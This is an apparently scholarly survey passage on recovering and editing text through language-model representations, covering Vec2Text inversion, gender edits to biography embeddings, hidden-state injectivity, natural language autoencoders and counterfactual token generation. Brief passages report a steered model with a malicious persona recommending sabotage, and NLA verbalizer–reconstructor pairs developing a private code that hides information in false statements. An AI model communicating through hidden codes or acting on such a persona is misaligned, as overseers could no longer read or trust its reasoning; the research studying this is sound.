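The inversion step uses Vec2Text, a method that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They wanted to know whether someone who obtained a database of embeddings could read the private texts behind them. Vec2Text first trains a model to guess a text from its embedding alone. A second model, the corrector, then improves the guess repeatedly:

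$$\hat s_{t+1} = \mathrm{corrector}\big(h,\ \mathrm{enc}(\hat s_t),\ h-\mathrm{enc}(\hat s_t),\ \hat s_t\big).$$

In each round, the encoder embeds the current guess *ŝ*ₜ. The corrector then writes a new guess from the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. The difference indicates what the guess still gets wrong. A small network converts each of these three vectors into 16 token-sized vectors, so the corrector's input for a guess of *n* tokens contains 48 + *n* vectors.

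Morris and colleagues trained the corrector to produce the true text from the first model's guesses, using texts they already had. They trained it to correct each guess only once, but it keeps improving a guess when they apply it repeatedly. The table follows one biography of a glass artist. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

| Guess | Born | Described as | Cosine similarity to the target |
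|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 1974 in Erlangen | an artist | 0.85 |
| Second | 18 August 1954 in Egeland | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third | 25 August 1954 in Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 in Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

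On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right, and 50 rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word. A search over several candidates raised this to 92.0%. With a search width of four, for example, the corrector proposes four revisions of each of the four current guesses, and the search keeps the four of these 16 whose embeddings are closest to the target. Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, the same procedure recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens.

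Re-embedding each guess is essential. In a separate test without the search, 50 rounds recovered 52.0% of passages, but a corrector trained without the guess's embedding recovered only 4.2%. The first guess makes little difference, since 20 rounds recovered 50.0% of passages when starting from random tokens and 51.6% when starting from the first model's guess. The final text therefore depends mainly on the target embedding, as decoding edited embeddings requires.

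The 92% figure comes from favourable conditions. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on different data and allowed only five rounds of correction, without the search. With GTR-base, they exactly recovered 11.1% of general instructions and 14.8% of health-related ones, all 60 to 80 characters long. With a newer OpenAI encoder, they recovered 24.5% and 47.4%. Most of the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose still had nearly the same meaning as the original.

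Avitan and colleagues trained their own inversion model because the median biography in BiasInBios has 72 tokens. They trained it on 64-token Wikipedia passages and then on the biographies, so it also learned what a typical biography contains.

### Three edits to a lawyer's biography

They compared LEACE, which erases gender, with MiMiC, which maps one gender's biographies onto the other's. A third intervention, MiMiC+, pushes MiMiC's result further in the same direction:

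$$f_{+}(h) = f_{\text{MiMiC}}(h) + \alpha(\mu' - \mu), \qquad \alpha = 2,$$

where *μ* is the mean of the source class and *μ′* that of the target class.

The published paper reverses the difference, printing it as *μ* − *μ′*, and describes the push as going towards the source class. This must be a mistake. Suppose the male mean is 2 and the female mean is −1. MiMiC moves the average male biography to −1, and the formula above moves it on to −7. The printed version would instead move it to 5, making it look more male than it did originally. In the first version of the paper, *What Changed?* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), the push goes towards the target class. The samples in the published appendix also fit this direction, since men become women and women become men.

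With *α* = 2, the average edited biography is three times as far from the source mean as the average real biography of the target class. MiMiC+ exaggerates the concept as well as flipping it, as AlterRep does with *α* = 4.

The paper's main example is the biography of a Florida lawyer, Barry Wax, who was on the Super Lawyers list for 2017–2018.

| Version | Name and pronoun | Year on the list | Type of work |
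|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Barry Wax, "he" | 2017–2018 | "a variety of different issues" |
| LEACE | Barry Wax, "his" | 2018 | "a variety of practice areas" |
| MiMiC | Ms. Wax, "her" | 2016 | labour and employment, real estate, bankruptcy, family law |
| MiMiC+ | Ms. Barry, "her" | 2016 | family law, including "spousal care", child custody and legal malpractice (listed twice) |

LEACE left the subject of this biography male. MiMiC produced a plausible female version but added four specialities that the original doesn't mention. MiMiC+ turned the first name into a surname and narrowed the practice to family law. Avitan and colleagues mark additions like these as stereotypical or otherwise undesired. The changed year has no obvious connection with gender and may just be an inversion error.

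The appendix has clearer cases of a changed profession. After MiMiC, a paediatrician's certificate came from an academy of nurse practitioners instead of the American Board of Pediatrics. After MiMiC+, a man with the credentials "MD" became a woman with "RN" (registered nurse). One would expect this kind of error from the worked example of surgeons and nurses.

### How human judges saw the edited biographies

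Five native English speakers compared original biographies with edited ones. They identified the gender of each text's subject and chose which text was more readable and which had better grammar. Each row of the table gives results as percentages from 100 comparisons.

| Edit | Gender before (male / female / unclear) | Gender after (male / female / unclear) | More readable (original / edited / same) | Better grammar (original / edited / same) |
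|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 3 / 97 / 0 | 82 / 17 / 1 | 71 / 21 / 8 | 37 / 6 / 57 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 90 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 86 / 5 | 41 / 44 / 15 | 30 / 18 / 52 |
| MiMiC+, female to male | 12 / 87 / 1 | 84 / 16 / 0 | 76 / 14 / 10 | 38 / 13 / 49 |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 91 / 9 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 | 41 / 46 / 13 | 34 / 21 / 45 |
| LEACE, female | 11 / 85 / 4 | 66 / 26 / 8 | 55 / 16 / 29 | 36 / 16 / 48 |
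| LEACE, male | 92 / 5 / 3 | 64 / 32 / 4 | 52 / 28 / 20 | 29 / 13 / 58 |

After MiMiC altered the embeddings, the judges saw 82% of the originally female biographies as male and 86% of the originally male ones as female. MiMiC+ distorts the text more, but its extra push raised each figure by only 2 percentage points, which is well within chance for samples of this size.

LEACE turned most female biographies into male ones and left most male biographies male. The two "after" distributions are nearly the same (66 / 26 / 8 and 64 / 32 / 4), so the decoded text contains little information about the subject's original gender, as erasure intends. The text rarely looks neutral, because the inversion model was trained on biographies that nearly always use "he" or "she". Avitan and colleagues don't explain why the model usually writes "he". It may treat an erased embedding as male, a risk of erasure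 that Canby and colleagues pointed out.

Some of the LEACE texts mix genders. In one, "She focuses her practice" precedes a sentence about "Mr. Robinson". In an example from *What Changed?*, a yoga teacher is "he" until the last clause, where an illness has given "her" perspective.

The edits also made many texts harder to read. Avitan and colleagues tested whether the judges preferred the original more than half the time, and found a significant loss of readability only for the two female-to-male edits. They conclude that the other edits didn't degrade the text. However, their test counts every "same" answer as a failure to prefer the original. Judges who had a preference also clearly found the original more readable than the LEACE version, by 55 to 16 for female biographies and 52 to 28 for male ones, and they preferred the original's grammar in all six comparisons. Only the male-to-female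 edits with MiMiC and MiMiC+ show no sign of reduced readability. The judges agreed only moderately about gender, and less about readability and grammar.

These comparisons can't show whether the edit or the inversion caused the damage, because the original biographies had gone through neither. *What Changed?* also reports an earlier round of judging that compared edited texts with texts that had only gone through inversion. It found no significant effect of the edits on overall writing quality, which suggests that inversion causes much of the loss.

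Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, gives a different impression of quality.

| Text | Perplexity under Mistral 7B | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Inverted without an edit | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The inverted texts have lower perplexity than the originals, and the edits barely change it. But a text can also have low perplexity because it is bland or repetitive. The inversion model tends to replace unusual details with common phrases, and a biography that lists legal malpractice twice may be easy to predict without being good. The perplexities show that the edits didn't produce gibberish, but they don't contradict the judges' assessments.

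### Which words changed

To look for patterns across thousands of biographies, Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in two sets of texts. One set had gone through the edit and inversion, and the other through inversion alone. They ranked each word *w* by

$$\log \frac{p(w,\ \text{edited})}{p(w,\ \text{not edited})}.$$

If the two sets are equally long and a word appears 30 times in the edited texts and 10 times in the others, its score is log 3, about 1.1. Words that inversion adds or removes equally often in both sets score zero. The analysis covered 7,578 male and 6,982 female biographies of up to 64 tokens.

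Pronouns, titles and first names changed as expected, but other words changed in line with stereotypes. When MiMiC made male biographies female, "maternal", "newborn", "domestic" and "geriatric" became more common, while "enterprise", "hardware" and "prof" became rarer. Doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms". When it made female biographies male, "managers" and "llp" (a type of law or accounting firm) became more common, while "classrooms", "caring" and "refugee" became rarer. MiMiC+ made similar changes, adding "nurses", "parenting" and "empowerment" to biographies of men.

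LEACE also shifted the vocabulary. Female biographies lost words such as "babies", "compassion" and "volunteering" and gained "authority" and "adventure". Male biographies gained "colleagues", "grace" and "advocates". We should expect this from a method that moves both groups to a common average.

*What Changed?* used a different score and a larger set of biographies, and found that biographies MiMiC had made male contained more instances of the common words "of", "the", "a", "at" and "for". The paper connects this with earlier findings that male authors use more articles and prepositions, although the gender here is that of the person described, who may not have written the biography.

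The longer word lists also contain a lot of noise. They include "upon", "picture" and the number 1215242727 alongside "maternal" and "nancy". The only frequency filter removed words that occurred fewer than five times, so a rare word can still get a high score by chance. A word that appears once in one set and six times in the other would outrank many words with real but smaller changes. Readers can easily pick out "happy" and "grace" as feminine and overlook "wilderness" and "bad", which are in the same list as "grace". The shifts in pronouns, titles and clusters of related words are more convincing than any single word.

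Avitan and colleagues interpret the patterns as evidence of gender bias in how language models encode text. That is possible, but the edits would produce some of these patterns even with an unbiased encoder, because MiMiC's map also captures the correlation between gender and profession in the biographies. The word lists therefore show what the edit changed, which depends on both the encoder and the dataset.

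### Using the edited texts to train a fairer classifier

String counterfactuals can also serve as training data. If a profession classifier learns from a male surgeon's biography and a female version with the same label, gender should become less useful for predicting the profession. Avitan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-based classifiers on the original biographies and their edited versions. They measured the gender gap in correct predictions as Singh and colleagues did. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. The table's figures are percentages or percentage points.

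| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Biographies inverted without an edit | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Biographies without gender words | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE versions | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC versions | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ versions | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

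All three kinds of edited text reduced the gap, and MiMiC+ reduced it the most, from 14.27 to 10.59. Accuracy hardly changed, and F1 rose slightly.

Deleting pronouns, names and other explicit signs of gender is much simpler and works nearly as well. It reduced the gap to 11.22, further than either LEACE or MiMiC did. Avitan and colleagues write that classifiers trained on the augmented data are fairer than those trained without gender words, but in their published results this is true only of MiMiC+. The same sentence appears in *What Changed?*, where it fits the results better because MiMiC (10.98) and MiMiC+ (10.04) both beat deletion (11.9), though LEACE (13.68) didn't. Augmentation is still better for accuracy, since deletion lowered both accuracy and F1.

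Unlike deletion, augmentation also doubles the training text. A fairer test would include classifiers trained on the originals plus unedited inversions, to measure the effect of extra paraphrased text, and classifiers trained on the originals plus copies in which a program had swapped "he" for "she" and changed the names. The paper reports neither, so it's unclear how much of the improvement requires editing embeddings.

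A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the edited texts are good counterfactuals. If MiMiC+ turns a male doctor's biography into one that describes a female nurse, but the label remains "physician", the classifier learns to predict "physician" from text about a nurse. Such wrongly labelled examples might reduce the gap by making the classifier more likely to label women as physicians. This could be one reason the method with the most stereotyped output gave the fairest classifier, though the experiment doesn't test it.

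Another possible problem is that the test data overlaps with the training data. The published paper gives the same counts of male and female biographies for the classifiers' training data as for the development-set biographies in the word analysis. It then tests the classifiers on the whole development set of 39,369 biographies. If both descriptions are accurate, 37% of the test biographies were also in the training data. This would give the classifiers trained on the original texts an advantage over the one trained only on inverted texts.

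### Separating the edit from inversion errors

An edited biography can differ from the original because of the edit or because of the inversion. The main control is to invert the unedited embedding, which gives the reconstruction

$$r = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}(\mathrm{enc}(s)).$$

Differences between *s* and *r* come from inversion alone. If inversion made the same errors with and without the edit, any difference between *r* and *s′* would come from the edit.

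Inversion damages the text considerably even when the embedding hasn't been edited. Training the profession classifier on reconstructions instead of originals cut its accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that inversion often changes numbers and places and paraphrases the text. In a sample from the instructions to the judges, the edited biography of a painter changed the art school and the teachers' names, and listed New Zealand twice among the countries. Without a reconstruction from that biography's unedited embedding, we can't tell which of these changes came from the edit.

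Comparing the altered text with a reconstruction of the original can still mislead, because inversion makes different errors on the two embeddings. One reconstruction placed a man's doctorate at Penn State's "Smeath School of Business", while the MiMiC version has the correct name, "Smeal". Another reconstruction moved a Denver college to "DeKalb, MN", while the LEACE version put it back in Denver. Neither correction follows from changing the person's gender. A small shift in the embedding probably changed which details the inversion model got wrong.

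Morris and colleagues found that their inversion model was very sensitive to small changes. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in GTR-base embeddings, the embeddings remained almost as useful for finding relevant documents, so most of the meaning had survived. But the reconstruction score, which measures overlapping word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. Their model had trained only on embeddings without noise, and the biography model had similarly trained only on unedited embeddings. LEACE and MiMiC shift embeddings along directions in which real biographies vary, which may do less harm than random noise, and the text recovered from their edits is clearly more coherent than the noise result would suggest. Still, the reconstruction baseline probably underestimates how many errors inversion makes on edited embeddings.

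Averaging over many biographies removes some of this noise, which is why the pronoun shifts are reliable while a changed year in one biography isn't. But averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on gender. Suppose an edited embedding encodes "female lawyer" clearly but has lost the details of the person's practice. An inversion model trained on real biographies will fill the gap with whatever is typical of female lawyers in its training data, perhaps family law. The unedited embedding still contains the details, so its reconstruction doesn't have this error. Comparing the two texts would make "family law" look like an effect of the edit, although the inversion model supplied it.

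Two further checks would narrow this down. The first is to shift embeddings by the same distance in random directions, as Ravfogel and colleagues tried to do for AlterRep, and count how many details change. The second is to compare the decoded text word by word with a true counterfactual, which Lemberger and Saillenfest's EEEC+ dataset provides. Avitan and colleagues recommend a controlled, synthetic test of this kind.

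Such a test would also need a criterion for which changes count as correct. *What Changed?* assumes that gender influences the text and that the text determines the embedding. It defines the counterfactual distribution as *p*(*T* | do(*Z* = *z*)), the distribution of texts *T* after an intervention sets gender *Z* to *z*. In Pearl's scheme, this is an interventional quantity, because it describes texts in general and holds nothing fixed about the particular biography. The published version drops the formula and describes its causal language as informal.

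## Whether an altered hidden state corresponds to any text

The inversion model in the biography experiments generates a text for any embedding it receives, even one that no biography could have produced. In models that process text from left to right, an unedited hidden state almost certainly comes from only one text, so a decoder has one correct output. Flipping a concept almost certainly creates a state that no text would produce, so a decoder can only return a nearby text or describe the state in words.

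### Why different texts have different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a left-to-right model gives different texts different hidden states at their last token, with probability 1 over the random choice of the model's weights before training.

The proof takes two texts, *s* and *s*′, and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights *θ*:

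$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Standard models consist of very smooth ("real-analytic") operations, so *d* is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different states. They then show that gradient descent can't move the weights into that set in any finite number of steps. Since the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of texts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

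To test this, they compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They counted two states as the same if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and the smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They also took the 10 texts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave 343 billion pairs, and again no two states were the same.

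The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2<sup>65,536</sup> values. There are more than 2<sup>67,000</sup> texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of these texts must share a last-token state. A sample of texts is unlikely to contain such a pair unless the rounding is coarse. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding the hidden states to 4 bits.

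The proof doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, or the averaged embeddings in the biography experiments.

### Recovering the text token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a text from its hidden states at one layer. In a left-to-right model, the first hidden state depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries tokens until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and repeats the search at the next position. For a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it needs at most *T* × *V* tries. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

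SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test texts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. It took 28 seconds per text on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It needs the hidden state at every position. In principle, the last state alone also determines the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the text from that state to future work.

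Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method whose errors are easier to examine. For each position, the method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of a token and adjusts it by gradient descent until GPT-2 Small produces nearly the right hidden state. It then finds the real tokens closest to that vector and tests them one by one. With up to 1,000 gradient steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token web texts exactly, and this rose to 97.5% when the limits were raised to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

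On the same 100 texts, the stronger setting recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token, while SIPIT recovered all 100 at 0.65. Most of the slower method's errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie so close together that a small error is enough to select the wrong token.

SIPIT also works when the hidden states contain noise, as long as the noise at each position is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce. This guarantee doesn't help with counterfactuals, because an edit that flips a concept but stays below that limit counts as noise, and SIPIT returns the exact original text.

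### Why a flipped state almost never has a text

We could list all texts one after another, so texts and their hidden states are countable. A countable set of points has no volume in a continuous space, so a randomly chosen vector has probability zero of being the hidden state of any text. The same is true of a text's hidden state after a random shift.

Researchers compute their edits from the model's own hidden states rather than choosing them at random, so an edited state might conceivably match the state of a real text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this almost surely doesn't happen when the edit adds the difference between two class means, as the shift of means does. Their proof extends Nikolaou and colleagues' argument to the distance between an edited state and the state of any other text.

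An altered hidden state can still match a real text's if the added vector is exactly the difference between that text's hidden state and the original one. Mishra and colleagues show that if the same vector is also added at the next position, the hidden states there almost surely won't match. AlterRep, MiMiC and the gradient searches shift each hidden state by a different amount, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. But none of them is designed to reach the hidden state of a particular text, so there is no reason to expect an exact match.

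The argument rules out a text whose hidden state exactly matches the flipped one, but a text could still come close. Fractions are countable too, yet there is a fraction as close as we like to any real number. We would need experiments to find out how close the nearest text's hidden state is to a flipped one.

Mishra and colleagues looked for such texts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They tried two kinds of edit, with 10 prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unedited states, but after the edits it failed to match even the first token. They then picked the token with the nearest hidden state at each position, and in most cases this recovered the original prompt. For instance, one edit gave the model a malicious persona, and it recommended sabotage when asked about getting ahead at work. The nearest tokens formed the original question, which the unedited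 model answered with ordinary advice about setting goals.

This search covered only texts of the same length and built them one token at a time, so it may have missed a closer text. It still shows that a decoder that only minimises distance can undo the edit, though most of the decoded biographies did change gender.

### Re-encoding the decoded text

We can check a decoded text by running it through the model again. Suppose that *h* is the original hidden state, *h*′ is the flipped one, and *ĥ* is the state of the decoded text at the same layer and position. The check has two parts:

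1. **Is *ĥ* near *h*′?** The distance can't be expected to reach zero, so it needs a comparison. One is the distance between *h* and *h*′, which is what a decoder would get by returning the original text. Another is the error when the decoder reconstructs an unedited state.
2. **Is *ĥ* on the intended side of the concept boundary?** A probe that didn't guide the edit should answer this. It has an easier task here than when Canby and colleagues applied validation probes to edited states, because *ĥ* comes from a real text, like the probe's training data.

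Suppose the concept lies along the first axis, with its boundary at zero, and the edit flips (0.5, 2) to (−0.5, 2). The table shows three possible decoded texts.

| State of decoded text | Distance from flipped state | Side | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 1.0 | original | The decoder has returned the original text |
| (−1.5, 2.6) | 1.2 | intended | The concept has changed and little else has |
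| (−0.6, 5) | 3.0 | intended | The concept has changed, but so has something else |

The first text is the nearest, but it fails the second part of the check. The third text passes that part but fails the first part.

Słowikowski and Majewski used the first part on unedited states. Re-encoding a correctly recovered text reproduced the hidden states with a total squared error of around 10<sup>−11</sup>. The error was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of a wrongly recovered text, so they could detect failures without knowing the original. Flipped states won't show such a clear gap, because even the best text leaves some error.

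A text can also pass both parts without being a good counterfactual. If changing a lawyer's speciality hardly moves the embedding, re-encoding won't reveal the change, so someone still has to compare the two texts. Comparing what the model does next from *ĥ* and from *h*′ also helps. In the persona example, the advice differed, which showed that the nearest text had lost the effect of the edit.

### Natural language autoencoders

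Another option is to describe the hidden state in words without looking for a text that would produce it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer, *V*, receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, *R*, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average error

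$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state is to the original. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries.

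They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, this fraction rose from 0.3–0.4 after the initial training to 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs.

### Editing a description to change the model's behaviour

The reconstructor lets researchers change a hidden state by editing English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally rhymed it with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced every element of the rabbit rhyme, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". They then rebuilt a hidden state from each version of the description and added the difference Δ between the two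 to the original state:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Subtracting one rebuilt state from the other cancels any reconstruction errors they share. With a large enough *α*, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

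Replacing the hidden state outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently made the older Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes.

In the couplet experiment, adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of the formula and added the resulting vector there. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired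 answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments support interventional claims, since they compare how often the model gives certain outputs with and without the edit.

### Invented details and unstated knowledge

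NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

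Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, investigated why better reconstruction doesn't remove false claims. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, and checked whether the rebuilt state became less accurate. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the description's gist. Editing one detail may therefore produce almost the same hidden state, which could be a reason to change every mention of the rabbit rhyme at once.

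Dingeto attributes the weak grounding mainly to specific facts being absent from the hidden state, since probes recovered them much less accurately than the gist. But if every text has its own hidden state, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies, the details are still there in principle, though perhaps in differences too small or too tangled for a probe or an NLA to use.

The verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which false statements carry information the reconstructor can use. This happened in all five standard training runs on Dingeto's synthetic data, and a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of the coded information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But paraphrasing and translation preserve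 false claims, so these tests could miss the kind of code Dingeto found.

Descriptions can still bring out information that a model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained information that a more capable model could use. This fits an earlier finding in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that, on some tasks, descriptions of hidden states add nothing to what a model can work out from the input text.

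Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. However, this training made the NLA less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the hidden state. That is a drawback for describing flipped states, because the description should report what differs from the original text.

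Descriptions are less useful for predicting what a model would have done. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the NLA description whether the hint had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the model without the hint. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that NLAs and two other tools for reading hidden states didn't help predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the NLA output only 0.6% of the time.

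### Identifying a state, explaining it and finding its text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurately reconstructing a hidden state from a description shows only that the description identifies the state. Their example is a model that must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered Texas equally well from both, the two descriptions would receive the same score. A false account of what a hidden state does could also score as well as a true one if it led to the same vector.

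Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited descriptions changed the model's behaviour, but they interpret this more cautiously than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who take the reward experiment as evidence about the model's beliefs. In their view, the word "penalty" leads to a hidden state that affects the answer, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Their objection matters most to people who want to know why a model did something. A description that leads to the right hidden state may still be enough to flip a concept.

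Even an accurate description of a flipped state differs from the state's counterfactual text. In the couplet experiment, the counterfactual text would be a different first line, as close as possible to the original, that puts the model in nearly the edited state when it reaches the line break. The edited description is a commentary on a poem about a mouse. If the model read that description in place of the first line, it would end up in some other hidden state. Many first lines could also fit the same description.

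In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to what a counterfactual text requires, because their method, AVPO, trains an inversion model to reconstruct the source text from its last hidden state. They first trained the model on texts of up to 64 tokens, then trained it to prefer reconstructions that kept the right names and numbers and let another model answer questions about the original. With hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, their best version scored 0.625 out of 1 on questions about the gist and 0.623 on questions about details. The best earlier method, which answers questions directly from the hidden state, scored 0.454 and 0.531.

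The re-encoding check works on AVPO's output but not on an NLA description, which isn't meant to produce the same hidden state when the model reads it. But more than a third of the outputs from the best version of AVPO consisted largely of repeated phrases. The inversion model also learned only from the hidden states of real texts, so when given a flipped state, it could fill gaps with typical details, as the biography model may have done.

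## Changing one token of a story while keeping the sampling noise

Researchers can also get a counterfactual text without decoding an edited hidden state. They change a word in text a language model has written and have the model rewrite everything after it with the same sampling noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. It needs no inversion model, so the new text contains no inversion errors.

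### Captain Lyra becomes Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story about a captain, with a happy or a sad ending. The model wrote about Captain Lyra, who spends years looking for the Golden Isle, which grants a single wish. She finds a chest of treasure there, but the island fades when she touches the gold, and she realises she has lost the love of her crew and family. The researchers then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model regenerate everything after that sentence in two ways.

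With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. Maeve looks for eternal youth, meets a sea goddess who vanishes, and finds a box with a disappointing secret. With the original noise, the whole second sentence stayed the same, as did the start of the third, "After a lifetime of searching". The original continues "Lyra finally spotted the island on the horizon", while the new version has "she finally spotted its shimmering shores". From there the plot changes too, and Maeve wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, who walks out of the mist.

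The version with fresh noise is one example of what the model might write about Maeve, so it belongs to Pearl's interventional level. The version with the original noise answers a counterfactual question about this particular story. Neither is enough to show that captains called Maeve tend to get happier endings, which would take many stories.

Other small edits to the first sentence varied widely in their effects. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the ship, a rival captain appeared and defeated Lyra. When they replaced "sea" with "blue", Lyra was reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words of the story. They had expected that a captain's name would not affect the plot, and they conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes.

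Some of the divergence may come from misaligned sampling noise. The Lyra and Maeve stories diverge at the word "Lyra", which the edit had made very unlikely, so some other token had to replace it. If the model splits "Lyra" into two tokens and "she" is only one, every later word is one step out of line with its original noise. Noise from the wrong step is no better than fresh noise at reproducing the original, so the two stories could drift apart even if the model treated the names as interchangeable.

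### Infer the noise, make the change, recompute

The method follows a general recipe for counterfactuals, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. **Infer the noise.** Work out which noise values could have produced what happened, and how likely each of them is.
2. **Make the change**, leaving the noise alone.
3. **Recompute** everything that depends on the change, using the noise from step 1.

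An ordinary intervention draws new noise instead of recovering the noise that produced the original text. If someone recorded that noise during generation, recovering it is trivial and the counterfactual is a single text. Otherwise, many noise values could have produced the original, so the counterfactual is a probability distribution over texts. Chatzi and colleagues record the noise, while Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from existing text.

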